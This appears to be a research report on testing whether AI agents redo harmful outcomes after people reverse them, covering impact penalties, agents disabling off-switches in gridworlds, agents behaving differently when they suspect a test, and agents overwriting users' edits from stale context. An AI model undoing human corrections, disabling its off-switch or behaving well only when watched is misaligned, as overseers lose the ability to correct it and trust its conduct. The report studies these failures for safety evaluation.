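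To see how much of this could be luck, the testers can calculate the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if they repeated the experiment:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.075 × 0.925 / 40) ≈ 0.084, or 8.4 points

A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 39 points, which is 1.96 standard errors, or about 16 points, on either side. The agent probably redoes the harmful change more often than the harmless one, but the gap could be small or very large.

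Forty runs per condition is a small sample even for a gap this wide. If the true rates were 30% and 7.5%, the difference would be statistically significant in only about three out of four experiments of this size. If they were 15% and 7.5%, an 80% chance of a significant result would require roughly 275 runs per condition.

Even if the agent leaves the copy alone in all 20 runs, it might still delete the archive in later ones. If its true restoration rate is p, the chance of seeing no restorations in 20 runs is (1 − p)^20. This falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so 20 clean runs are compatible with an agent that would delete the archive about one time in seven. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 clean runs.

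All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, which is doubtful when runs share a saved state. Forty continuations from one saved state show only what the agent tends to do after one particular deletion, since something unusual in that state's history may affect all forty. The testers should therefore use many saved states and several harms.

In a study by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the two Gemini models took shortcuts 14.8 points more often than the other eight models. Treating all 1,680 runs as independent would give an interval of about 11 to 19 points. The researchers instead repeatedly drew whole tasks at random, with replacement, and recalculated the difference each time. This gave a wider interval, 5.2 to 26.6 points, because much of the difference depended on which of the seven tasks were in the sample.

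### If the agent recognises a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may leave the archive alone when it would otherwise have deleted it, or do the opposite. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that models may behave well because someone is testing them, or badly because they realise that a simulation has no real consequences.

*SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it showed signs of suspecting a test, compared with 39% of the others. But in one episode, a model reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with a hazardous pour.

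Searching an agent's reasoning for suspicion that it is being tested is worthwhile but can miss a lot. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs, and they note that they can't know how often a model suspected a test without writing it down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention being tested.

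Making the setting more realistic should help. Lim and Neo took recordings of real coding sessions, cut them off partway, and had another model play the user from there. In 900 such tests, no model stated outright that it was in a test, and only five showed some suspicion. A model judge rated the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, and clearly more realistic than scenarios a model had written from scratch. A reversal test could likewise begin with the log of an agent that had spent weeks producing real reports.

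An odd event can still raise suspicion after a realistic beginning. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. Three of the five suspicious runs in Lim and Neo's study involved the write-protected file, and in one of them Kimi K3 raised the possibility that the lock was a "test/sandbox mechanism". A deleted archive that returns three times may look just as contrived. A routine message from the storage team would make the first return more believable, and testers should report the first round separately in case later rounds raise suspicion.

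The harmless file only partly corrects for an agent's suspicion that it is being tested. If suspicion made the agent more careful with every file, both restoration rates would fall. But an agent that suspects a safety test may be especially careful with the file whose loss would hurt someone. That would shrink the gap between the two rates, and an agent that seeks the harm could look like one that doesn't.

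## Would a penalty for side effects make an agent leave the reversal alone?

A penalty for side effects can make an agent leave a reversal alone without giving it any regard for the people who made the reversal. The agent loses reward for changing the world, and the penalty for causing the same harm again may be larger than the reward for doing so. The size of the penalty depends on the reference state against which changes are measured. With the reference state that did best in early experiments, the penalty can be small enough that the agent causes the harm again. An agent can even gain by destroying something that people have just repaired if the most obvious reference state is used.

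### A price on change

In reinforcement learning, designers give an agent a number, its reward, after each step, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that its total reward goes up. The reward normally covers the task and nothing else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that such an agent might cause major disruption around it for even a tiny advantage on the task. Nobody can list every vase, file and person that the agent should leave alone. An *impact measure* gets round this by making the agent pay for changing the world at all:

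reward at each step = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

The *baseline* is the reference state, d is how far the world deviates from it, and λ is the penalty per unit of deviation. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples that help in setting λ. An agent crossing a room should walk round a vase, which takes only a little longer. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs. So λ should be high enough that an agent won't break the vase to save time, but low enough that it will still break eggs to make the omelette.

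The deviation could be a count of changed objects, but then someone would have to say which objects matter. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, *relative reachability*, counts lost options instead:

d = the average, over all states x, of max(R(baseline; x) − R(current; x), 0)

R(s; x) is 1 if s is already x. Otherwise, it is multiplied by a fixed factor, such as 0.99, for each step the agent would need to get from s to x, and it is 0 if the agent can't get there. Smashing a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the deviation is large. Because of the "max", lost options add to the penalty and new ones don't change it.

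Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this into *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent pays for changing its ability to achieve them:

penalty = the sum, over the auxiliary goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. ∅ means doing nothing. The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The absolute value bars make the penalty apply to gains in ability as well as losses. Random goals are useful because a broken vase makes it harder to achieve every goal that involves vases, including whichever one the designer should have specified.

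From the start, Turner and colleagues wanted to protect people's chance to correct an agent by changing its goal or switching it off. They describe a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward was wrong. The designers fix the reward at once, but the equipment stays broken. It is a different case if a person repairs the equipment while the robot keeps operating, and how the formulas treat that case depends on the baseline.

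### What a second deletion costs

Both papers compare three baselines:

- The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

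Take the archive again, with the script that rejects any report that disagrees with the old figures. The agent has deleted the archive, the operator has put a copy on the second disk, and ten steps remain. Deleting the copy would let more reports through and earn the agent 5 points. Let the deviation be 1 when the data is on neither disk and 0 when it is on either, and let λ be 2. Assume that nobody will recover the data again. (All these numbers are invented.)

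| Baseline | What it contains | Cost of deleting the copy now | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the data, which existed when the agent began | 2 × 10 steps = 20 | 5 − 20 = −15 |
| Inaction | the data, which only the agent would have deleted | 2 × 10 steps = 20 | 5 − 20 = −15 |
| Stepwise inaction | the data at the moment of deletion, but not afterwards | 2, once | 5 − 2 = +3 |

The agent leaves the copy alone under the starting-state and inaction baselines but deletes it under the stepwise baseline. The first two baselines contain the data at every remaining step, so the agent would be penalized ten times for deleting the copy. Under the stepwise baseline, it receives a penalty only at the step when it deletes the copy, because from the next step on, the data is missing whether or not the agent acts.

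The full stepwise penalty in Krakovna and colleagues is more elaborate than this but gives the same answer. A simple stepwise comparison would miss delayed damage, such as when an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and it breaks two steps later. They therefore simulate one future after the agent's action and another after doing nothing, and take a weighted average of the difference over all future steps, with weights that add up to 1. If the data is missing throughout one future and present throughout the other, the average difference is still 1 and the penalty is still 2.

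The penalty depends on the state of the disks and how the agent's actions change it, not on the operator's decision, so the first two rows don't show that the agent respects that decision. If the agent had never touched the archive and nobody had repaired anything, deleting it with ten steps left would carry the same penalty of 20 under the first two baselines and 2 under the third. An agent that holds back when the penalty is 20 would delete the copy if doing so gained it 21.

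The agent might also wait. If the 5 points are still available at the end, the agent can leave the copy alone for nine steps and delete it on the tenth. It then loses points for one step of deviation under every baseline and has a net gain of 3 points. A tester who stopped watching after the fifth step would record that the agent left the repair alone.

### Why reliable repair makes harm cheaper

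In the table's scenario, nobody recovers the data a second time. Suppose instead that the operator always restores the copy one step after the agent deletes it. Under the starting-state and inaction baselines, the penalty for each deletion is then 2 points instead of 20. If each deletion still earns 5 points, the agent gains a net 3 points a round for as long as the operator keeps restoring the copy.

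The same thing happens to the stepwise penalty when the simulated future includes the operator. If the operator would recover the data ten steps after the deletion, and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the average deviation is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.1, so the penalty for the deletion drops from 2 to about 0.2.

If relative reachability ignores distance, R is 1 for any state the agent can be sure of reaching eventually, so a harm that somebody will certainly repair carries no penalty. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out more generally, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, that penalising only irreversible effects may allow an agent to repeat reversible ones indefinitely. A reversal test uses reversible harm. Such a penalty might stop the agent from wiping the only backup, which would be irreversible, while leaving it free to delete the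 copy every night.

### When the damage came first

Now suppose the archive was lost in an accident before the agent started. When the agent is halfway through the reports, the storage team finds a backup and restores the archive. The agent's task doesn't depend on whether the data exists.

Under the starting-state baseline, the recovered archive is a deviation. With λ at 2 and ten steps left, the agent loses 20 points if it leaves the archive alone. Deleting the archive at once restores the baseline and avoids the whole penalty, so the agent has an incentive to delete it even though doing so doesn't help with the task.

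The other two baselines don't have this problem. The storage team would have recovered the archive even if the agent had done nothing, so both the inaction and stepwise baselines include it. The penalty for deleting it is 20 under the inaction baseline and 2 under the stepwise baseline.

Whether the starting-state result holds in full depends on the deviation measure. Consider a world with only two states, one with the archive and one without it. The agent can delete the archive in one step and has no way to get it back. With a factor of 0.99, the formulas give:

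| Deviation measure | The agent deletes an archive that was there | People recover an archive that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, losses only | ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5 | ½ × (1 − 0.99) = 0.005 |
| Relative reachability, all changes | ½ × (1 + 0.01) = 0.505 | ½ × (1 + 0.01) = 0.505 |

In its original form, relative reachability penalizes the recovery a hundredth as much as the loss, because recovering something mostly opens up options. The agent would still benefit slightly from deleting the archive, but almost any other disadvantage would outweigh that. If gains count as much as losses, as they do in AUP, the agent's penalty for the storage team's work is as large as its penalty would be for deleting the archive itself.

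An observer who saw the agent delete the recovered archive would probably conclude that its goal was to destroy the data. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, the agent did intend the loss, as a means of lowering its penalty. The designers would have created that motive by adding the penalty for safety.

### Interference, offsetting and clinginess

Researchers found related problems in small simulated worlds before language-model agents were a concern. One is *interference*, in which an agent prevents changes it didn't cause. In one of the worlds in Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent has to reach a goal square nearby. It can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is interference, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.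 Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty and a starting-state baseline scored 0. They kept the person from eating the sushi because it existed when they began.

The inaction baseline solves this, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it leads to *offsetting*, in which the agent cancels the useful effects of its own work. In another of these worlds, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt after collecting the 50 points. Agents with the standard, discounted form of relative reachability and this baseline scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

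The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because the agent is penalized for the rescue only once. The second deletion drew such a small penalty for the same reason. An agent penalized only once for a change has no reason to undo it, whether the change is good or bad.

Offsetting isn't always bad. If an agent with an inaction baseline had deleted the archive and could recover it, it would have a reason to undo the deletion, because it would avoid a 2-point penalty for every step that the data was back. It would also avoid the penalty if the operator restored the data. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent would have no such reason to recover the archive, and it would lose another 2 points for doing so if the measure counted all changes.

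*Clinginess* is a broader form of interference, in which an agent tries to keep the world from changing because it is penalized for what other people do. The post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* describes a machine that pushes a vase to the left, after which a person decides to break it. The person could break it only because the machine had moved it. Penalizing the machine for the breakage gives it a reason to control what people do near vases, but not penalizing it lets it get people to do damage on its behalf. The post calls this trade-off potentially fundamental. A comment below it suggests that penalizing an agent for people's reactions might instead teach it to avoid undue influence on them, since putting everyone in stasis would also be a large effect.

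A reversal is also a human reaction to something the agent did. Suppose an agent mentions in a report that an archive has been missing for months, and the storage team recovers it as a result. If the agent had done nothing, the archive would still be missing. A penalty that uses an inaction baseline, counts all changes, and includes people's reactions would therefore penalize the agent for the recovery at every step, and the agent would gain by deleting the archive again. If the agent itself had deleted the archive, the same recovery would bring the world closer to the baseline and lower the penalty. Such a penalty can therefore make an agent favor one repair and oppose another, even though people have the same reason for both.

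### The 2019 experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are simulated boards of a few squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. Three of them bear on reversals:

- In Correction, the agent gets switched off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch. It can't reach the goal without doing so.
- In Offset, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting it back.
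- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the side effect is stopping it.

The agent earned 1 point for completing the task. The experimenters subtracted 2 points for the side effect, without showing this score to the agent. An agent that rescued the vase and left it safe scored 1, and one that then put it back scored −1. In Correction, the best possible score was 0, for an agent that let itself be switched off and never reached the goal.

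Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board. AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67. The results were all-or-nothing, with each agent either achieving the best outcome or not:

| Agent | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | failed | passed | passed |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | failed | failed | passed |
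| AUP, starting-state baseline | failed | passed | failed |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passed | failed | passed |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, losses only | failed | passed | passed |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | passed | passed | passed |

Full AUP also passed the other two tasks, which involved a crate that could get stuck in a corner and a person in the agent's way. A simpler version that learned by trial and error, without a model of the board, failed only the Correction task. Turner and colleagues averaged its learning curves over 50 trials and found that it worked with as few as five random goals.

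They explain the failure in Correction with a single auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays switched on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 0.996 × 250 = 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, 1 point, even though the real choice is between staying on and being off for good. Full AUP avoided this mistake by comparing a simulated future in which it disabled the switch and then did nothing for several steps with one in which it did nothing throughout.

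The trial-and-error agent and the one with the starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values an agent does better by never reaching its goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, and the penalty divided by the scale is exactly 1. The reward for reaching the goal is therefore 1 − λ, which is 0.33 when λ is 0.67 and negative when λ is above 1.

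These results also depend on implementation details. Krakovna and colleagues ran the same off-switch world with their own code, and every penalty with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the measure counted only losses, but not when it counted all changes. Counting all changes therefore made agents easier to switch off, but under a starting-state baseline it also gives the agent a large penalty when people repair something.

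None of the five tasks involves a person undoing something the agent has done. Despite its name, Correction tests whether the agent lets itself be switched off, which is a matter of self-preservation rather than outcome defence. An agent could therefore pass all five tasks and still delete the copy of the archive to earn 5 points.

### Penalties for language-model agents

The formulas are hard to apply to a language-model agent. Exact relative reachability compares every possible state with every other, and a disk with 1,000 files, each either present or deleted, already has 2^1000 states. AUP needs an estimate of how well the agent could achieve each auxiliary goal from whatever state it is in. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash.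 The agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash.

Two 2026 papers use parts of this idea. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's comparison with a cautious default action but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other evaluators, and it adjusts λ as losses occur. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) penalised agents for unauthorised favours to each other that harmed an absent team. The penalty cut the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced favours overall, from 77.5% of tasks to 70.5%. It applied only to a particular harm to a particular group, rather than to change in general.

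More often, researchers have dealt with side effects outside the reward. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, work on language-model agents has mostly examined risky actions during evaluation, for instance by having another model simulate the tools so that mistakes have no consequences. Other systems check each command before it runs. *POLAR* (2026) scores a planned action by how well people could undo it. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full score, one that people could only partly make up for keeps part of it, and one that irreversibly uses something up gets zero. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also sorts agents' actions by reversibility and cites the relative reachability paper.

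A check of this kind would probably stop an agent from wiping the only backup. It would be less likely to stop the agent from deleting a copy that the operator can recover in a minute, and it would treat the tenth deletion the same as the first. To catch repeated deletions, it would need a record of what people had already put back.

Tests of coding agents have mostly dropped the baseline and assess side effects by what the user wanted. Chen and colleagues count an outcome as unintended if the user didn't ask for it, a careful agent could have avoided it, and it breaks a normal expectation. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete the temporary files it has generated, deleting unrelated files in the same folder is not part of the task. Qu and colleagues score each action on whether the user had authorised it, because an agent can destroy a company's credentials and still get full marks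 on a test that only checks the finished work.

Whether an action was authorised is closer to what people care about than its distance from a baseline. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, point out that a baseline penalty ignores human preferences and may punish good side effects along with bad ones. But authorisation can change in the middle of a task. The agent might have believed that nobody needed the archive before the operator recovered it, but it has much less reason to believe so afterwards.

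### Giving the correction its own weight

An agent could take a repair into account by learning the penalty from people. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot that pushes a box across a rug because its designers never thought about the rug. A person can disapprove of the action, correct it or demonstrate a better route, and the robot learns which actions to avoid, including in other situations. An agent that learned this way could treat the recovery of the archive as a sign that people wanted the data, which would raise the penalty for deleting it. The task still takes priority in their design. The user sets how much performance the robot may give up to avoid side effects, since someone who would have to wait ten times as long for the box might prefer a dirty rug.

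Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reverses that order. Nayebi proves that, in a broad class of settings, no single reward can give an agent all the properties people want in an agent they can correct. Nayebi instead proposes five terms, weighted so that lower-ranked terms can't outweigh higher-ranked ones. In order, they are deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The low-impact term is a version of AUP, but because deference has its own term, the design doesn't rely on an impact measure to provide it.

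In the archive example, the 5 points belong to the task, which ranks last. The agent would have to wait for approval before deleting the copy, and no number of points could make up for skipping that step. The operator would presumably refuse. Nayebi's results are mathematical. Nayebi suggests how to estimate each term in a language model, but says that the signals for honesty and impact work at the length of a chat, about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and that agents working for hours with tools will need richer data. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for rewriting a goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts changes to the goal, but an agent that accepts a new goal may not accept that an archive has been restored.

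A reversal test can show whether a correction affects what an agent does, however its designers trained it. If the agent responds only to the cost of changing the world, it should delete a recovered copy as often as an archive nobody has touched, as long as the gain and the cost are the same. If it deletes the recovered copy less often, the recovery itself has deterred it. If it deletes the recovered copy more often, something about the recovery has made deletion more likely, possibly by confusing the agent.

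The total penalty can even rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose one agent deletes the archive three times, and the operator recovers it one step later each time. Another deletes it once, with ten steps left, and nobody notices. With λ at 2 and a starting-state or inaction baseline, the first agent receives a penalty of 6 points and the second receives 20. The second agent caused the longer loss, but the first twice destroyed data that people had just recovered, and a reversal test would record two restorations of the harmful outcome for the first agent and none for the second.

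## When does an agent restore an outcome by mistake?

An agent can restore an outcome by mistake when it acts on information that the reversal made outdated. It may have an old copy of a file in its context, an old line in its instructions, or a note it saved in an earlier session. Some agents also repeat an action because of where the message about it appears. The more often these mistakes happen, the less a restoration shows about what an agent seeks, so testers need ways to detect them.

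### The lost update

Database engineers call the simplest case a *lost update*. Suppose a bank account holds 100 euros and two clerks open it at the same time. One adds a deposit of 50 and saves 150. The other, whose screen still shows 100, subtracts a withdrawal of 30 and saves 70. The account should hold 120, but the second save erased the deposit, although neither clerk meant to remove it.

A person and an agent who share a file can do the same. Suppose a nightly script deletes every folder on the company's two disks that isn't on a list of folders to keep.

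1. The agent reads the list, which names the reports, the archive and the templates.
2. The agent needs space, so it takes the archive off the list and saves the file. The script deletes the archive that night.
3. The operator recovers the archive to the second disk and puts it back on the list.
4. The agent starts making charts and wants to protect their folder. Its context still contains the list from step 2, so it writes out a complete new file naming the reports, the templates and the charts.
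5. The script deletes the archive again.

The file's history shows that the archive was removed from the list, the operator put it back, and it was removed again. The second removal happened when the agent was only trying to add a folder for charts.

Whether an agent restores an outcome by mistake depends largely on how it writes its changes. Many tools let an agent replace a single passage by giving the old text and the new text. An agent that used such a tool to add the charts after the templates would not have changed the operator's line.

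Databases often prevent lost updates by checking, when they write to a record, whether it has changed since the writer read it. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies this to agents that share files. Each file has a version number, and an agent must give the number it last read when it tries to write to the file. If that number is out of date, the system rejects the write and returns the current contents with a list of the changes.

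The code editor Zed at first only gave the model a list of files that had changed since it last read them, as the code in *assistant edit tool* shows. Feldman's *Fix stale edits* made an edit fail if the file's modification time differs from the one recorded when the agent last read it. That record starts out empty when someone reopens a saved conversation, and an edit goes ahead if there is no record, even though the old copy may still be in the context. Testers who resume an agent from a saved state should therefore not count on such a guard to prevent lost updates.

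### Telling the agent that a file has changed

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, measured how often models rely on an old copy after someone restores a file. They gave agents 40 questions, along with documents in which they had altered a relevant fact, such as a date. Once an agent had read the altered passage, they restored the original and then graded the agent's answer against it. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40:

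| What the agent received after the file was back to normal | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The exact changes, which it had to look at before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| A corrected context, or an order to read the file again | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notice seems to have helped mainly by getting agents to reopen files. In the GLM runs with a notice, the agent answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reopened a file afterwards, and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. These agents could only search, read and answer, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have written the old text back, though a model that answers from an old copy would presumably also write from it.

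A log entry showing that the agent opened a file may not prove that it is using the current version. In *Manual changes to files are not seen by agent*, a user of the coding service Replit describes telling the agent about an edit and watching it display "opening faq.tsx", then answer from the old version. Testers should check that the new text is in the agent's context.

### Reports from the Cursor forum

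Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have complained that the agent undoes their edits. In *Agent keeps applying removed code*, a user asks for a change, deletes part of the result and then asks for another change. The agent makes the new change but also puts the deleted code back. *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries* describes the agent undoing small corrections to spelling and code in the same way.

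Staff replied to that second complaint that this is a known issue. They said the agent receives a list of the user's edits and an instruction like "if the user reverted it, leave it as is", but the model doesn't always follow that instruction. Staff also replied in *Editor can lose/overwrite code during iterative edits* that the agent may overwrite an edit even when the new request is unrelated to that code. They advised users to mention the edit explicitly in their next message.

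An agent may also not know that the user has undone its changes. In *Give The Agent Context About Reversions (undos)*, a user undoes the agent's changes and asks for a different approach. The agent, apparently unaware of the undo, tries to reverse the changes itself and fails because the files no longer match its copy. This agent didn't restore the changes, but one that assumes its old code is still in place could write it back along with its next change.

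These complaints don't show how often the problem occurs, because people whose agents left their edits alone had little reason to post. The posts also don't include logs that would show whether the model wrote its old copy back or the editor failed to save, and one user did see write operations hang.

The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during training and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test with changes that were deliberately awkward to preserve. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for not overwriting them, and the three GPT-5.6 models scored between 0.73 and 0.83. When the models also had to complete the task correctly, all four scored between 0.32 and 0.44.

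A model trained not to revert users' edits may leave a repair in place even if its behaviour is otherwise directed at the harmful outcome. This makes a reversal test harder to interpret when the model doesn't restore that outcome.

### Instructions that describe the old state

An agent can notice a change and still reverse it because its instructions describe how things used to be. Many software projects contain a file of standing instructions that agents read before they start work. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which this file specified one convention and the existing code used another, as happens when a team changes its code and forgets to update the file. Xu and Wu then had two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, add a feature to each project.

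Without further guidance, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but in those runs 86.2% of its choices still followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The agent's program presents the file as instructions and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less weight, so that text hidden in a web page can't take over an agent. When the user's instructions included one sentence giving existing code precedence over documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped. If the agents' goal had been to restore the old conventions, one sentence would probably not have been enough to stop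 them.

Suppose a document on the company's disks says that nobody may store archives there. An agent could then delete the recovered copy even though it knew the storage team had just put it back. Confirming that the agent had read the storage team's message wouldn't reveal that the document led to the deletion.

### Notes from earlier sessions

Some agents save notes that their program loads into later sessions. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when such a note contains a dubious claim. It uses the term *persistent sycophancy* for cases where an agent accepts a user's claim, saves it in a note, and relies on it in a later session.

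In one task, a user mentions several times during a five-message chat that throwing belongings away is wrong. The experimenters wipe the conversation but keep any notes the agent chose to save. In a new chat, they ask the agent for the introduction to a guide on clearing a cluttered room, then ask two neutral questions about its answer. A model then judges how much the agent's answers rely on the user's claim.

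Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 tasks of this kind on 16 models, each in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Later answers wrongly relied on the claim 68.1% of the time when the agent had saved it and 35.6% of the time when it hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the agent also gave the claim more authority in its note than the user had, for example by recording an opinion as a settled fact.

They tested corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3, with two messages of correction between the chats. These are the failure rates when the later questions were about the same subject as the claim:

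| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The user tells the agent to treat all its notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Retracting the claim can only help in later sessions if the agent saves the retraction. Otherwise, the next session starts from the same note as before. The gains from every correction look small partly because MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs and failed 30% to 33% of the time even when it had saved nothing, which left little room for improvement.

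An agent may not fix its notes when asked. After two requests, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes, although the failure rate had fallen to about the level of runs without a saved claim.

The nightly-report agent could fail in the same way. After the first deletion, it might save a note that old archives are safe to delete. The operator explains that another team needs the data, and the agent agrees. The next night's session begins with the note but not the explanation, so the agent deletes the copy.

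### Where the message appears

An agent that finds a file it has already deleted might conclude that the deletion failed, and repeating a failed command is often sensible. Whether the agent repeats the command can depend on how the program reports the failure. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this with failed tool calls. The right response was to repeat the call after a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, and to stop and tell the user after a permanent one, such as a refusal of permission.

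Agent programs normally leave an error message in the tool's output. When the message was there, five of six models repeated the call after a temporary fault at most 37% of the time. When the researchers removed the failed attempt from the history and restated the error in a note next to the user's request, the same five models responded correctly almost every time.

For Llama models, this arrangement had a serious drawback. The table shows how often Llama-3.3-70B stopped after a permanent fault:

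| What the model saw | Stopped |
|---|---|
| The failed attempt, with the error in the tool's output | 95% |
| No failed attempt, and a note with advice to stop | 2% |
| The failed attempt, then the same note in a new user message | 100% |

Even when the researchers used stronger wording and told the smaller Llama-3.1-8B not to call any tool again, it didn't stop in any of 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 when they put a new user message after the failed attempt.

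The effect varies a lot between models. Without the two Llama models, the average difference between the two arrangements of the note was close to zero. Woo and colleagues tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size for the strongest agents. Still, testers who announce a reversal in only one way can't tell whether a repeated deletion is related to the announcement.

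### Checks for a reversal test

| Possible cause | Check | What the log may show |
|---|---|---|
| An old copy in the context | Have the agent read the file again just before it writes, and confirm that the new text is in its context | The agent writes its old copy, plus whatever the new task required |
| An outdated instruction | Search the standing instructions for descriptions of the old state, and correct them | The agent mentions the conflict and follows the instruction |
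| A saved note | Open the notes, correct the false statement and start a new session | The program loads the note before the agent deletes the copy |
| The form of the announcement | Keep the words the same, but move them from the tool's output to a new user message | The restoration rate changes with the position |

Testers can save the state just before a restoration and start several branches from it, applying one check to each and leaving one branch unchanged. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent removes the archive from the list in 30 of 40 continuations of the unchanged branch, but in only 2 of 40 after reading the list again. In that case, most of the restorations were probably lost updates.

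Comparing the archive with a harmless file also helps, but only if both are equally exposed to these causes. If the agent's notes mention the archive but not the harmless file, a false note could produce the whole difference between their restoration rates.

Wiping an agent's notes can also remove the goal that the testers are looking for. If the agent's behaviour really is aimed at the loss of the archive, that goal might be written in its notes. Wiping them would then stop the deletions, just as it would for an agent misled by a false note, and the testers couldn't tell the two apart. It is safer to correct only the false statement, such as a claim that nobody uses the archive, and leave everything else in place. If the agent still deletes the copy, and the notes also contain a line such as "keep the archive off every disk", that line may be the goal. But the testers should find out where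 the line came from, since the agent may have turned a user's passing remark into a rule.

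## What do coding agents do when a user changes the code against them?

Some coding agents remove a user's edit that gets in the way of their task, even after the user has told them to leave it alone, while others keep the edit and fail the task. The best evidence comes from SWE-Touch, a benchmark in which a simulated user repeatedly changes the code an agent is working on. It is probably the published experiment closest to a reversal test. But its agents are trying to preserve working code that somebody asked them to write, so their persistence can't show whether any of them seeks harm.

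### How SWE-Touch works

Users often change code while an agent is working on it. Tan and colleagues, who built SWE-Touch, found user changes in 59% of a collection of real coding sessions. SWE-Touch's 200 main tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a bug report and the project's code. It solves the task if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and no other test starts failing.

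They made the user's edits in three steps:

1. Find the code that matters. Three models attempted each task, and the researchers looked for lines that all of them had changed or, failing that, read.
2. Write a plausible mistake. A separate agent running GPT 5.5 wrote a small edit in that area, about seven lines on average, of the kind a confident developer might make by accident.
3. Check that it conflicts with the task. The correct repair has to pass the tests on its own, the user's edit has to fail them, and the two together have to fail as well.

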